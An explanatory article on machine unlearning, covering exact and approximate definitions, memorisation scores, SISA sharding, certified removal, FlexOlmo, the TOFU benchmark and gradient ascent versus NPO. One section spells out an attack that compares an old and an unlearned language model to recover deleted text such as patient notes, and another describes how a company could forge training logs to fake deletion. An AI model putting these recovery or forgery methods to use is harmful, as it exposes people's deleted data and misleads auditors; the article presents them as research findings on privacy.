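# Machine unlearning: how trained AI models are made to forget data, and why a phone number is easier to remove than a novel

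## What it means for a trained model to forget

Machine unlearning is the attempt to rid a trained model of chosen training data, or of what it learned from that data, without retraining it from scratch. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. Most of the early work responded to privacy law, above all the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a qualified right to have companies erase their personal data. Requests now also cover copyrighted books, knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, and training examples later found to be wrong.

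Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019) begin *Making AI Forget You* with an email one of them received from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million people. Some participants had withdrawn, and the Biobank wrote that researchers should stop using their data. Deleting those participants from a table takes seconds, but researchers had already trained thousands of classifiers on Biobank data, and a classifier doesn't store each person's data in a separate row that can be deleted.

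### From text to weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to compute how probable each possible next word is. The weights start out more or less random. The training program feeds in text such as "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", an example from OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, and compares the model's probabilities with the word that came next. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have made that word more probable, and adjusts all the weights by tiny amounts accordingly. After many repetitions on other sentences, the model gives high probabilities to "right", "around" and "back" as the next word.

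During training, each passage shifts a great many weights by tiny amounts, so no weight belongs to any one passage. Later passages shift the same weights again, and the size of each shift depends on the earlier ones. Subtracting the shift that one passage caused therefore doesn't give the model that would have existed without it, because the later shifts would have been different too. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) attributes the difficulty to deep networks being highly non-convex, which roughly means that training can arrive at many different solutions, and a small early change can lead to a different one.

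Data is easier to remove from some simpler models. In least-squares regression, as Ginart and colleagues point out, a direct calculation removes one data point's influence from the fitted weights. A nearest-neighbour classifier answers by looking up the most similar stored examples, so deleting a record from storage also removes it from the model.

OpenAI describes its models as "learning machines, not databases" in its *Approach to data and AI*, and states elsewhere that they keep no copies of their training data. The models do differ from databases in the way that matters for deletion, since nobody can look up a document in the weights and erase it. But the statement about copies is misleading if readers take it to mean that the text cannot come back out. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that models memorise part of their training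 data exactly or almost exactly. A passage that a model reproduces word for word must be in the weights in some form. The paper adds that the training dataset, unlike the model, does behave like a database. An engineer can find a document there and remove it, as long as this happens before training.

### The retrained reference

Researchers judge unlearning by comparing the resulting model with one trained without the data to be forgotten. D is the full training data. The forget set, S, is the part of D whose effect somebody wants to remove, and the retain set, D ∖ S, is the rest. A training procedure A turns a dataset into a model, so A(D) is the model in use. The retrained reference, A(D ∖ S), is a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. An unlearning procedure U takes the model in use, the forget set and usually the rest of the data, and returns a changed model, U(A(D), S,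 D).

Comparing the changed model with the reference weight by weight would not work. Training starts from random values and shuffles the data, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. Ginart and colleagues therefore stated their definition in terms of probability distributions. Unlearning is exact if, for every dataset D and every forget set S,

U(A(D), S, D) has the same distribution as A(D ∖ S).

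Under the strict definition, unlearning succeeds if, after thousands of runs, no statistical test can distinguish the resulting models from models retrained without the deleted data. Retraining from scratch meets this definition trivially, so some researchers treat the whole challenge as one of reducing computation. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, that matching answers on a list of prompts is not enough. Mercuri and colleagues use a looser definition that compares the models' outputs on each input and ignores their weights. Two models can meet this definition and still differ internally, which matters once outsiders can download the weights and train them further.

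Approximate unlearning relaxes "the same distribution" to "nearly the same". The usual formulation has two parameters, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), and requires that for every set R of possible models:

Pr[A(D ∖ S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D ∖ S) ∈ R] + δ

Here Pr is the probability over the random choices in training and unlearning, and R can be any collection of models, such as all those that complete a certain sentence with a certain name. The number e is about 2.718, and ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities. δ is a small extra allowance, which Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, explain as a cap on the chance that the ratio bound fails. If ε = 0.1, δ = 0.001 and 20% of retrained models complete the sentence with the name, the unlearned model must do so with a probability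 between about 18.0% and 22.2%. A procedure that reduced this probability to zero would break the first inequality, so forgetting too much also counts as a failure. When ε and δ are both zero, the definition becomes exact unlearning.

Requiring the new weights to lie close to the retrained ones isn't enough, because even a small difference can reveal that an example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues show this with a small linear model in which each training example affects only one weight. That weight is above zero if the example was in the data and exactly zero otherwise. A procedure that shrinks the weight to 0.001 brings it very close to its retrained value, but anyone who sees the 0.001 can tell that the example was there. Their own method adds random noise during training to hide such residues, and they prove that it works for linear classifiers. According to Bogen and colleagues,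 such proofs don't carry over easily to generative models.

The definition is modeled on differential privacy, a property of training procedures that limits how much any single record can change the resulting model. If training already has that property, one record can be forgotten under the definition without changing the model. However, Guo and colleagues note that training this way usually makes the model significantly less accurate.

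### Memorisation score and cross-influence

Examples differ greatly in how much they change a model, and two scores measure this. The first is the memorisation score, which Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated for whole image collections. For a training example i with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, it is

mem(i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, for f trained on D] − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, for f trained on D without i].

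*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates memorisation with a photo of a cat labelled "chair". Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of models trained with the photo call it a chair, while only 2% of models trained without it do. The photo's memorisation score is the difference, 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93. For an ordinary, correctly labelled cat photo, 98% of models trained with it and 96% of those trained without it might give the right answer, a score of 0.02.

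Cross-influence applies the same subtraction to a different example, j:

xinf(i, j) = Pr[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ, for f trained on D] − Pr[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ, for f trained on D without i].

Let j be a second photo of the same cat, correctly labelled "cat". If 84% of models trained with the mislabelled photo classify j correctly, compared with 90% of models trained without it, the cross-influence is −0.06, meaning the mislabelled photo makes models slightly less likely to classify j correctly.

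Computing the scores directly requires retraining many times without each example, which takes millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 models on the large ImageNet photo collection, each on a random 70% of the images, and compared the models that had seen a given image with those that had not. About 32% of the images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more, and on inspection the high-scoring images were a mixture of unusual pictures and mislabelled ones. The unusual pictures were useful to the models, since removing the memorised images lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. The results for 1,462 test images depended noticeably on particular memorised training images, and 1,298 of these depended on a single one. These percentages come from image classifiers and don't measure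 how models memorise novels or phone numbers, but Triantafillou and colleagues point to a generalised version of the score for language models.

### Why a correct result may still answer

Together, the two scores show what correct removal should do to a model. If a forget set has low memorisation and low cross-influence, removing it should leave the model unchanged. If memorisation is high and cross-influence is low, the model should fail only on the deleted examples. If both are high, the model should also get worse on other examples.

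Triantafillou and colleagues imagine a dataset of simple shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star, while the retain set has many other circles but few other stars. A model retrained on the retain set still recognises the two deleted circles because it has learned from the other circles, but it gets the star wrong. Unlearning aims to match this retrained model, so a procedure that made the model fail on the circles would be unsuccessful.

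The same thing happens with text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes an experiment that took passages a language model had recited, removed them from its training data, and retrained the model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of those passages word for word. With a looser filter that also removed approximate matches, the share fell to about 1%. Most of the surviving recitations therefore probably drew on near-copies that the exact filter had left in place. Retraining fully excluded the forget set in both cases, so the result depended on how broadly the experimenters defined that set.

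Drawing that edge can be hard. Bogen and colleagues observe that someone who wants an image model to forget Spider-Man can delete every copyrighted picture of him they find and still miss pictures of people in Spider-Man costumes at Halloween. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would probably work, but it would also remove a great deal that nobody asked to remove. Even with a clean forget set, a model retrained without one person's records may still infer that person's state of health if the prompt supplies an address and some demographic details and the retain set covers enough similar people.

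### Removal, suppression and related techniques

Much of what goes by the name of unlearning in work on language models never aims at the retrained reference. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the overuse of the term, sort these techniques by intent, while granting that the boundaries blur. The fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris can serve as an example:

- Knowledge editing overwrites the fact, so that the model answers "Rome", ideally to reworded questions too.
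- Refusal training teaches the model to reply that it doesn't know.
- Suppression lowers the probability of "Paris" as an answer. One common method, gradient ascent, runs the training step in reverse on the chosen text.
- Obfuscation distorts the model's internal activity on the topic, so that its answers become vague or unreliable.
- An output filter leaves the weights alone and blocks the answer on its way to the user.

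In the strict sense, a model has forgotten the forget set (the data to be removed) if it answers as though it had never trained on it. If the forget set is one guidebook to Paris, the model will still name Paris as the capital of France, because that fact also appears in the rest of its training data.

Reliable suppression is enough when the only worry is that users might see something. Bogen and colleagues argue that a law requiring the removal of training data would be different, because suppressed information may remain in the weights and resurface. They also note that a system that blocks pictures of Spider-Man must itself have some way of recognising him.

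It is hard to distinguish suppression from deletion with the usual tests, which look only at outputs. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examined the internal features of image classifiers after applying 12 unlearning methods. It located features specific to the "forgotten" class, strengthened them while the model was running, and checked whether the model could recognise the class again. For most of the methods, it largely could. Recognition also came back after retraining from a pretrained checkpoint, but this is weaker evidence because the checkpoint already contained general visual features, so such a model is not a true retrained reference. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models, where some that seemed to have forgotten under standard tests gave different results when researchers changed the questions.

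Output tests can also reward the wrong behaviour. Many measure how closely a model's answer overlaps with the original text and treat less overlap as better. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model gets a near-perfect score by refusing everything, while the retrained reference does worse because it may give a partly correct answer drawn from other sources.

### The dispute over the word

In 2026, two groups argued that the field should stop using "unlearning" for several different tasks, but they proposed conflicting definitions. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified dataset, judged against a model retrained without that data. Triantafillou and colleagues call that task "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour when one has only some examples of it.

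Their definition of unlearning adds a larger set, S_full, which contains every training example of the concept to be forgotten. The forget set S is a sample from S_full, and unlearning succeeds if the resulting model is indistinguishable from A(D ∖ S_full), a model that never trained on the concept. If S contains all of S_full, untraining and unlearning are the same task. They differ most when S holds only unmemorised examples, because untraining then leaves the model as it is, while unlearning has to change it a lot.

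There are practical reasons to separate them. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which methods built for untraining failed badly when given only part of the corrupted data. The two also need different tests. A membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether a given example was in the training data, is a sensible check on untraining. But a model could pass it for every example in the forget set and still retain the concept in full.

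The real disagreement is over requests such as "forget how to make a bomb". Yoon and colleagues treat these as a matter of policy, because someone has to decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of ordinary chemistry as well, and that decision can't be derived from the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues consider such requests a central case of unlearning. But they concede that S_full is often impossible to list in practice, and that a handful of examples does not determine which concept they illustrate. They also exclude very general abilities, such as detecting edges in an image, for which no natural S_full may exist. These concessions undermine a good part of their argument, because the reference model for a concept with unclear boundaries depends on someone first choosing what the concept includes.

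Both papers answer objections. One is that users only care whether the model answers. Yoon and colleagues accept this where exposure is the only risk, but reply that the data may also have left the model with a derived capability, a general skill that survives when recall is blocked. Another objection is that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model. They respond that researchers should then name the best available substitute or make a weaker claim. A third is that the retrained model may be a poor target, since it can invent answers where it lacks evidence or repeat the deleted information from other documents. They agree, but say that keeping a model silent on a subject is a policy goal, separate from removing the influence of data.

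Others would keep "unlearning" as a broad term, either because policy-driven removal also makes a model "forget" or because qualifiers such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" could distinguish the meanings. Yoon and colleagues consider work on policy goals useful but a different problem, though they would accept qualifiers that commit a paper to a particular guarantee and baseline. Triantafillou and colleagues are less satisfied with the existing labels "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", because it is unclear whether they describe the procedure's input or its output. They also reject the suggestion that each paper can define its own problem, because results would remain hard to compare. Usage has not yet followed either proposal. The survey by Xu and colleagues, which covers research up to August 2026, keeps "unlearning" as the general heading, under which it distinguishes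 data deletion, behavioural suppression, knowledge editing and changes to the weights.

Whichever of these terms is used, a person may ask a developer to remove a phone number, and a publisher may ask the same developer to remove a novel. Why is the phone number usually easier to remove, and when is it not?

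## Deleting one person's records by retraining part of a model

Research on unlearning began with a simpler request, in which a person asks a company to erase a record that the company itself collected. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people this right in several situations, such as when they withdraw the consent the company relied on, but makes exceptions for purposes such as freedom of expression. The article does not mention trained models, which leaves room for dispute over how far the duty to erase extends beyond the stored record.

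Demands for deletion predate the regulation. In 2014 the European Union's highest court ruled that people could require search engines to remove certain results about them. By October of that year Google had taken down more than 170,000 links, according to *New 'machine unlearning' technique wipes out unwanted data quickly and completely* (2016), an announcement from Lehigh University. Yinzhi Cao of Lehigh and Junfeng Yang of Columbia University wanted systems to also delete everything they had computed from a record.

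### Storing a model as sums

In Cao and Yang's 2015 method, the learning algorithm uses only a small number of sums computed from the training data. Suppose a spam filter learned from 400 spam messages, 120 of which contain the word "prize". It stores both totals and estimates that 30% of spam contains the word. If someone wants one of those 120 messages erased, the program subtracts one from each total and gets 119 out of 399, or about 29.8%. The deletion is exact because a filter trained from scratch on the remaining messages would have the same totals. Cao and Yang tested the method on four existing systems: a recommender, a spam filter for social networks and two malware detectors.

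The method works when the developer can decide which sums to keep before training starts. This isn't possible for neural networks, because each training step depends on the earlier ones. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that subtracting a record's contribution anyway leaves an error that can grow without bound unless training takes only a few steps.

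*Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (Tavory, Gade and colleagues, 2026) describes a hybrid method that returns to subtraction. It fixes the overall structure of a predictor in advance and stores local corrections to its predictions as sums. Subtracting from the sums removes a person's label, such as whether they clicked on an advert, but the rest of their record may still have shaped the fixed structure. To remove the whole record, the developer has to learn the structure from data that nobody can ask to delete, which makes the predictor somewhat less accurate. Some deletions also trigger a complete rebuild.

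### Shards, slices and votes

For neural networks, Bourtoule and colleagues accepted that retraining was necessary and tried to make it smaller. They call their procedure SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". With 20 shards it goes as follows:

1. Divide the training data at random into 20 parts, called shards, so that each record is in exactly one of them.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between the models.
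3. Within each shard, divide the data into slices. Train on the first slice and save the weights as a checkpoint, then add the second slice, continue training on both, save again, and so on.
4. To classify a new input, give it to all 20 models and take a majority vote.
5. To delete a record, find its shard and slice, load the checkpoint from just before that slice came in, and continue training without the record. The other 19 models stay as they are.

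The result is exact because no weight that remains in use ever depended on the record. Slicing requires only extra disk space, but it helps less than sharding. If the record is in the first slice, the shard's model must be retrained from scratch. On average, slicing speeds up the retraining of a shard by a factor of at most 1.5, however many slices there are. The vote must also be independent of the training data. Bourtoule and colleagues considered training another model to weight the votes, but they might then have to retrain that model too after a deletion request, and the gain in accuracy was modest.

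The tests used SISA with 20 shards and 50 slices per shard on shopping records (Purchase), photos of house numbers (SVHN) and the ImageNet photo collection. The baseline was a single model retrained once for the whole batch of deletion requests.

| Dataset | Training examples | Deletion requests | Speed-up | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 250,000 | 8 | 4.63× | under 2 |
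| SVHN | about 605,000 | 18 | 2.45× | under 2 |
| ImageNet | about 1.28 million | 39 | 1.36× | 19.45 |

The ImageNet figure counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's top five guesses. The loss is so large because ImageNet has 1,000 categories and each model trains on only a twentieth of the collection, or about 64 photos per category. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced this kind of loss by starting every shard's model from one that had already learned from public images. This brought the top-five loss below one point on a smaller photo collection with ten shards. But the exact guarantee covers only the data added after that starting point. If someone's photo was in the public images, it has influenced all ten models.

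### Why the saving disappears

The speed-ups in the table fall mainly because the number of requests rises. With 20 shards, a random request misses any given shard with probability 19/20, so K requests all miss it with probability 0.95^K. The expected number of shards that need retraining is therefore

20 × (1 − 0.95^K).

One request affects one shard, or 5% of the data. Twenty requests affect 12.8 shards on average, or 64% of the data, because some fall in the same shard. A hundred requests affect 19.9 shards on average, so the company has to retrain on almost all of the data. For the batches in the table, the formula gives 6.7 shards for Purchase, 12.1 for SVHN and 17.3 for ImageNet.

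Handling requests one at a time doesn't help. Ignoring slices, each request takes a twentieth of the computation of a full retraining, so a hundred requests take as much as five full retrainings. Using more shards delays the problem but leaves each model with less data, and beyond 20 shards accuracy fell by more than five points even on the easier tasks. Bourtoule and colleagues estimated that the benefit ends at about three requests per shard.

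They expect real demand to stay below that limit, since Google's experience with the right to be forgotten suggests deletion requests for only about one record in a million. But the saving depends on the number of requests per shard, not on their share of the data. In a dataset of a billion records, one in a million is a thousand requests, enough to reach all 20 shards. A company with that much data could use more shards, as long as each model still had enough data to learn from.

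If a company can predict who will ask for deletion, it can group those people's records in a few small shards. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated this for three countries with different rates of deletion requests. Expected retraining fell, but accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for random shards. They also warn that people a model treats unfairly may be more likely to withdraw their data, and that grouping them could make its predictions even less fair.

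### Calculating the correction

Certified removal, the method of Guo and colleagues, replaces retraining with a calculation. Let w* be the trained weights of a linear classifier. The new weights are

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ.

At w*, the pulls of all the training examples on the weights cancel out. Taking one example away upsets this balance, and Δ, the gradient of that example's share of the training loss, measures by how much. H, the Hessian matrix, describes how steeply the loss on the remaining examples curves, and so how far the weights must move to restore the balance. This is one step of Newton's method, which treats the loss as a quadratic function. For least-squares regression the loss is quadratic, so the step is exact. For logistic regression, a common kind of classifier, a small imbalance remains, of at most

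4γC² / (λ²(n − 1)),

where n is the number of training examples, C is an upper limit on the pull of any single example, γ limits how quickly the curvature changes, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights.

The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and convex, which together with the penalty ensures that there is a single best set of weights, and that the developer has found it. It also assumes that the inputs have limited size and that training included random noise to hide the remaining imbalance. The amount of noise sets a budget, each deletion uses some of it, and when it runs out the developer has to retrain from scratch. A larger budget makes the model less accurate. On a collection of scene photos, Guo and colleagues accepted a drop in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3% to allow for more than 10,000 deletions. Each deletion took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining.

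The size of the correction varies widely between examples. In a classifier for handwritten 3s and 8s, oddly shaped digits needed the largest corrections and typical ones the smallest. This agrees with the high memorisation scores of unusual photos.

The loss of a deep network is not convex, so Guo and colleagues apply their method only to a final linear layer. The layers beneath it must be trained on public data or with differential privacy. Even for simpler models, *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) disputes that one Newton step is accurate enough in high dimensions.

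### From classifiers to language models

None of these methods carries over directly to a large language model. Language models are deep networks, which rules out both subtraction and the proof behind the Newton step. For a model with 7 billion weights, the matrix H would also have about 49 billion billion entries. SISA would be possible in principle, but each of 20 language models would learn from only a twentieth of the text, and all 20 would have to run for every word of an answer. Lizzo and Heck (2026) add in *Unlearning in LLMs* that even partial retraining is too expensive at this scale, and that a developer can't add shards and checkpoints to a model already trained in the usual way. SISA also relies on each record being in a single shard, but a person's details may appear in many web documents.

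A developer can keep a single model by recording its training in enough detail to repeat it. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) does this for language models with billions of weights. To delete a document, the system returns to a checkpoint from before the document's first use and replays the rest of the training without it. The result matches, bit for bit, a separate run of the same recorded training without the document. The replay is short if the document came late in training, but the system has to replay nearly everything if a request covers documents scattered throughout the data.

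Other designs keep data that people may want to delete in separate parts of the model. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built the most fully tested of these, FlexOlmo, at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities. They first trained a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general web text. They then made seven copies of certain layers, called experts, and trained each on one further dataset, such as news, code or Reddit posts, while keeping the rest of the model fixed. A router decides which experts process each token, using a separate row of numbers learned from each expert's dataset. Removing an expert and its row therefore removes its dataset from the model without retraining.

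When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its other scores hardly changed. Across 31 tasks, the full model averaged 52.4 and the public model alone averaged 42.4. Separate training can lower scores. In a smaller version with four datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while a similar model trained jointly on all the data scored 51.5 but used about twice the computing power. With equal computing power and half the data, joint training reached 46.3.

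The 52.4 average was achieved with an optional last step that tunes the whole router on public texts chosen for their resemblance to the separate datasets. This step weakens the guarantee, because each dataset influences which texts are chosen and so leaves a trace in the rows of the other experts. The version without this step averaged 51.3, so strict removability lowers the average by about one point.

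FlexOlmo makes it easy to delete a whole dataset, but not one person's records. To remove one article from the news data exactly, the developer would have to retrain the news expert on 50 billion tokens. If the article was in the public data, the developer would have to retrain everything, since every expert started from the public model. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) gives each training example its own learned entry in an external memory, so the developer can delete an example by deleting its entry. All these designs share SISA's basic trade-off, which is that the smaller the part that has to change after a deletion, the less the rest of the model can have learned from the deleted data.

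### What two versions reveal

Exact deletion makes the new model safe to inspect on its own. But it doesn't protect the deleted data from someone who also has the old model, because the differences between the two point to what the developer removed. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) first demonstrated this for classifiers. An attacker who compared the outputs of both models could often tell more reliably whether a record had been in the training data than one who used a standard attack on the original model, especially if that model had not overfitted.

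With language models an attacker can recover the text itself. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, assume that the attacker has both versions, or saved word probabilities from both, and knows how a deleted passage begins. If p is the old model's probability for a possible next word and p′ the new model's, the attack scores the word by

log p′ + w(log p − log p′),

where w is a number above 1 that exaggerates the difference. Take an invented patient note in which the next word is "asthma". The old model gives "bronchitis" 40% and "asthma" 30%, so on its own it would guess wrong. The new model gives them 45% and 10%. With w = 2 the score amounts to p²/p′, which is 0.90 for "asthma" and 0.36 for "bronchitis", and the attack picks the right word.

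Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on several datasets, then repeated the fine-tuning without a tenth of the data. Using both versions of Phi-1.5, they recovered 22.4% of the deleted BBC news passages word for word, compared with 10.1% using the old version alone. For Llama 2, the figures were 43.8% and 38.4%. On artificial patient notes, where the attacker knew details such as a name and date of birth, using both versions raised the rate from 14% to 21%, while the new version alone revealed nothing. Much of the exposure therefore comes from access to the old model, and access to the retrained version adds to it. The deleted text was also repeated two or three times during fine-tuning, so the rates are probably lower for text that appears only once among trillions of words of training data.

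There is no good defence yet. Adding ten times as much unrelated text as had been deleted reduced the recovery rate only slightly. Adding enough random noise during retraining largely cancelled the attacker's advantage, but left the model barely better than before fine-tuning. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that access to both versions of the model also makes it easier to identify records still in the training data, which affects people who never asked for deletion. The risk is greatest for models with downloadable weights, since the developer can't recall old copies.

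### Why the weights prove nothing

A person who asks for deletion may also want proof of it, but the new weights can't provide that, because different training data can lead to the same weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) compares training to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks, nobody can tell from the castle whose brick was used.

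A detailed training log doesn't prove that a company retrained its model without a record either. The log lists the examples used at each step and the resulting weights, so an inspector can recompute the steps. But each step uses only the average effect of a batch of examples, and large batches have similar averages. A dishonest company can keep its old model and, in every logged step that used the deleted record, replace the batch with another that has almost the same effect. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small classifier of handwritten digits. For each step, they drew random batches of 1,000 images without the record and kept the best match. The recomputed weights differed from the logged ones by only about 10⁻⁶, which an inspector might attribute to rounding differences between computers. They tested only single steps of one small model, and a stricter inspection might catch this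 forgery.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that any definition of unlearning based on weights is mistaken. Their argument is convincing against tests that only measure how close the new weights are to retrained ones, since a company could pass such a test without changing anything. It is weaker against definitions based on probability distributions. Hand-picked batches may lead to weights that training on randomly chosen batches would almost never produce, and a company that rigs the choice of batches is using a different training procedure. In practice, though, an inspector in either case can't tell from one model which procedure produced it, because the model is a single draw from a distribution.

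An inspector can check the procedure. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, which can prove what data a given calculation used. It would not stop a company from actually running the substituted batches, so they would also want controls on where the training data comes from. Bourtoule and colleagues propose that regulators audit the code. SISA suits this because the auditor only has to establish that the company retrained one shard's model from the right checkpoint without the record and now uses the result.

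## Removing invented authors from a language model

Exact deletion is rarely practical for a large language model, so most research on these models uses approximate unlearning. Checking the result still requires comparison with a model retrained without the deleted data, which takes too much computation for a commercial model. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reduced the computation needed by having a model forget invented authors.

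TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) consists of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. GPT-4 wrote them from preset details such as birthplace, year of birth, genre and parents' professions. In a trial version without those details, a great many authors were born in 1975 and wrote books with "tides" or "shadows" in the title. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, on all 4,000 pairs, which means they trained the finished model a little further. No web page mentions these authors, so anything the model can state about them beyond a guess comes from this step. Fine-tuning a fresh copy of Llama without the authors chosen for removal produces the retrained reference and takes little computation.

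The forget set covers 2, 10 or 20 authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data, and the remaining authors form the retain set. The size of the forget set limits how much computation an unlearning method may use. Maini and colleagues had in mind a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. They doubt that it makes much sense to forget a former president or a pop star, who appears throughout the training data. Even for a private person, the benchmark is easier than a real request because it supplies a complete list of what to forget, which a company would first have to compile.

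### How TOFU scores a model

The scoring starts from the truth ratio, which measures how strongly a model prefers a right answer to wrong ones. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the correct answer and five false answers in the same style. The truth ratio is

R = average of P(false answer)^(1/length) ÷ P(paraphrased correct answer)^(1/length),

where P is the probability that the model gives to an answer after reading the question, and length is the number of tokens in the answer. The exponent turns the probability of the whole answer into a typical probability per token, so that long answers do not look less likely merely for being long. The paraphrase matters because the model has practised the original wording.

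One of the invented authors, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction, and one false answer is that she writes romance. In an example with made-up numbers, a model trained on her biography gives the correct paraphrase a per-token probability of 0.60 and the false answers an average of 0.30, so its truth ratio is 0.30/0.60, or 0.5. A model that never saw the biography might give 0.40 and 0.36, a ratio of 0.9. Real differences can be smaller. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an average truth ratio of 0.49 on the forget set before unlearning and 0.66 for the retrained reference.

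Forget quality compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the reference across the forget set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the share of each model's ratios that fall below a cut-off, and finds the largest difference between the two shares at any cut-off. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Researchers usually count a value above 0.05 as a pass. A model that avoids the right answers more than the reference does will fail, as the definition of approximate unlearning requires.

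Model utility measures the damage to knowledge that the model was supposed to keep. It combines three scores (the probability of the correct answer, the word overlap between the correct answer and the model's answer, and a version of the truth ratio) on each of three sets of questions, about the retained invented authors, real authors and general facts. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine scores, so a single very low score greatly reduces it. Eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.71 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

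### Running the training step backwards

Write θ for the model's weights, p for the probability that the model gives to an answer in the forget set, and ∇log p for the direction in which changing the weights raises log p fastest. An ordinary training step moves the weights a small distance η in that direction. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, moves them the opposite way:

θ ← θ − η ∇log p.

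The name refers to climbing the training loss, −log p. Equivalently, the method minimises

L_GA = log p, averaged over the forget set.

This quantity has no minimum. It is −0.7 when the answer has a probability of one half, −4.6 at 1% and −9.2 at 0.01%, and it keeps falling as long as the procedure continues. The gradient also grows as the answer becomes less likely. For a one-word answer with probability p, the gradient on the word's raw score (the number the model converts into a probability) has size 1 − p. It is 0.2 at a probability of 0.8 and 0.992 at 0.008, when almost nothing is left to remove.

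Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) named this outcome catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. Forget quality improves briefly, then drops, and utility falls to zero. The same weights produce facts about an invented author, grammar and everything else, and the loss counts every token of an answer, so gradient ascent penalises ordinary words along with the facts. Stopping early can help, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in the best time to stop.

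Gradient difference adds a term for the retain set:

L_GD = log p(forget answers) − log p(retain answers).

Each update now makes the forget answers less likely and the retained answers more likely. This slows the damage, but the first term can still fall without limit. Maini and colleagues tried both methods on Llama-2-7B. They also tried one that keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to the original ones, and another that trains the model to reply that it does not know. With two authors to forget, forget quality never rose above 0.01. With more authors, the runs that scored well on forgetting left models too damaged to use, and one answer about an author's future plans ended in "running running running". Gradient difference did more damage to subjects closer to the forget set. Answers about the retained invented authors deteriorated sharply and those about real authors less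 so, while general knowledge hardly changed.

### A push that fades

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, is the repair that Zhang and colleagues proposed. Preference optimisation is a common way of training chatbots on pairs of answers, which raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. NPO treats each answer in the forget set as a rejected answer with no preferred partner. Its loss is

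L_NPO = (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), averaged over the forget set,

where p₀ is the answer's probability before unlearning and β is a positive number that the experimenter picks. The loss cannot fall below zero. One update is

θ ← θ − η W ∇log p, with W = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β).

This is gradient ascent multiplied by a weight W that starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. The table shows a one-word answer whose probability starts at 0.8, with β set to 1 for simplicity. "Push" is the size of the gradient on the word's raw score.

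| Probability of the answer | Push, gradient ascent | NPO weight W | Push, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.0008 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

In the last row, where the answer is already gone, gradient ascent pushes about 500 times as hard as NPO. A smaller β delays the drop in W, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, W is still 0.77 when the answer has become a hundred times less likely. But the probability of a whole answer falls quickly. If every token in a 30-token answer becomes half as likely, the whole answer becomes about a billion times less likely, and W drops to 0.22.

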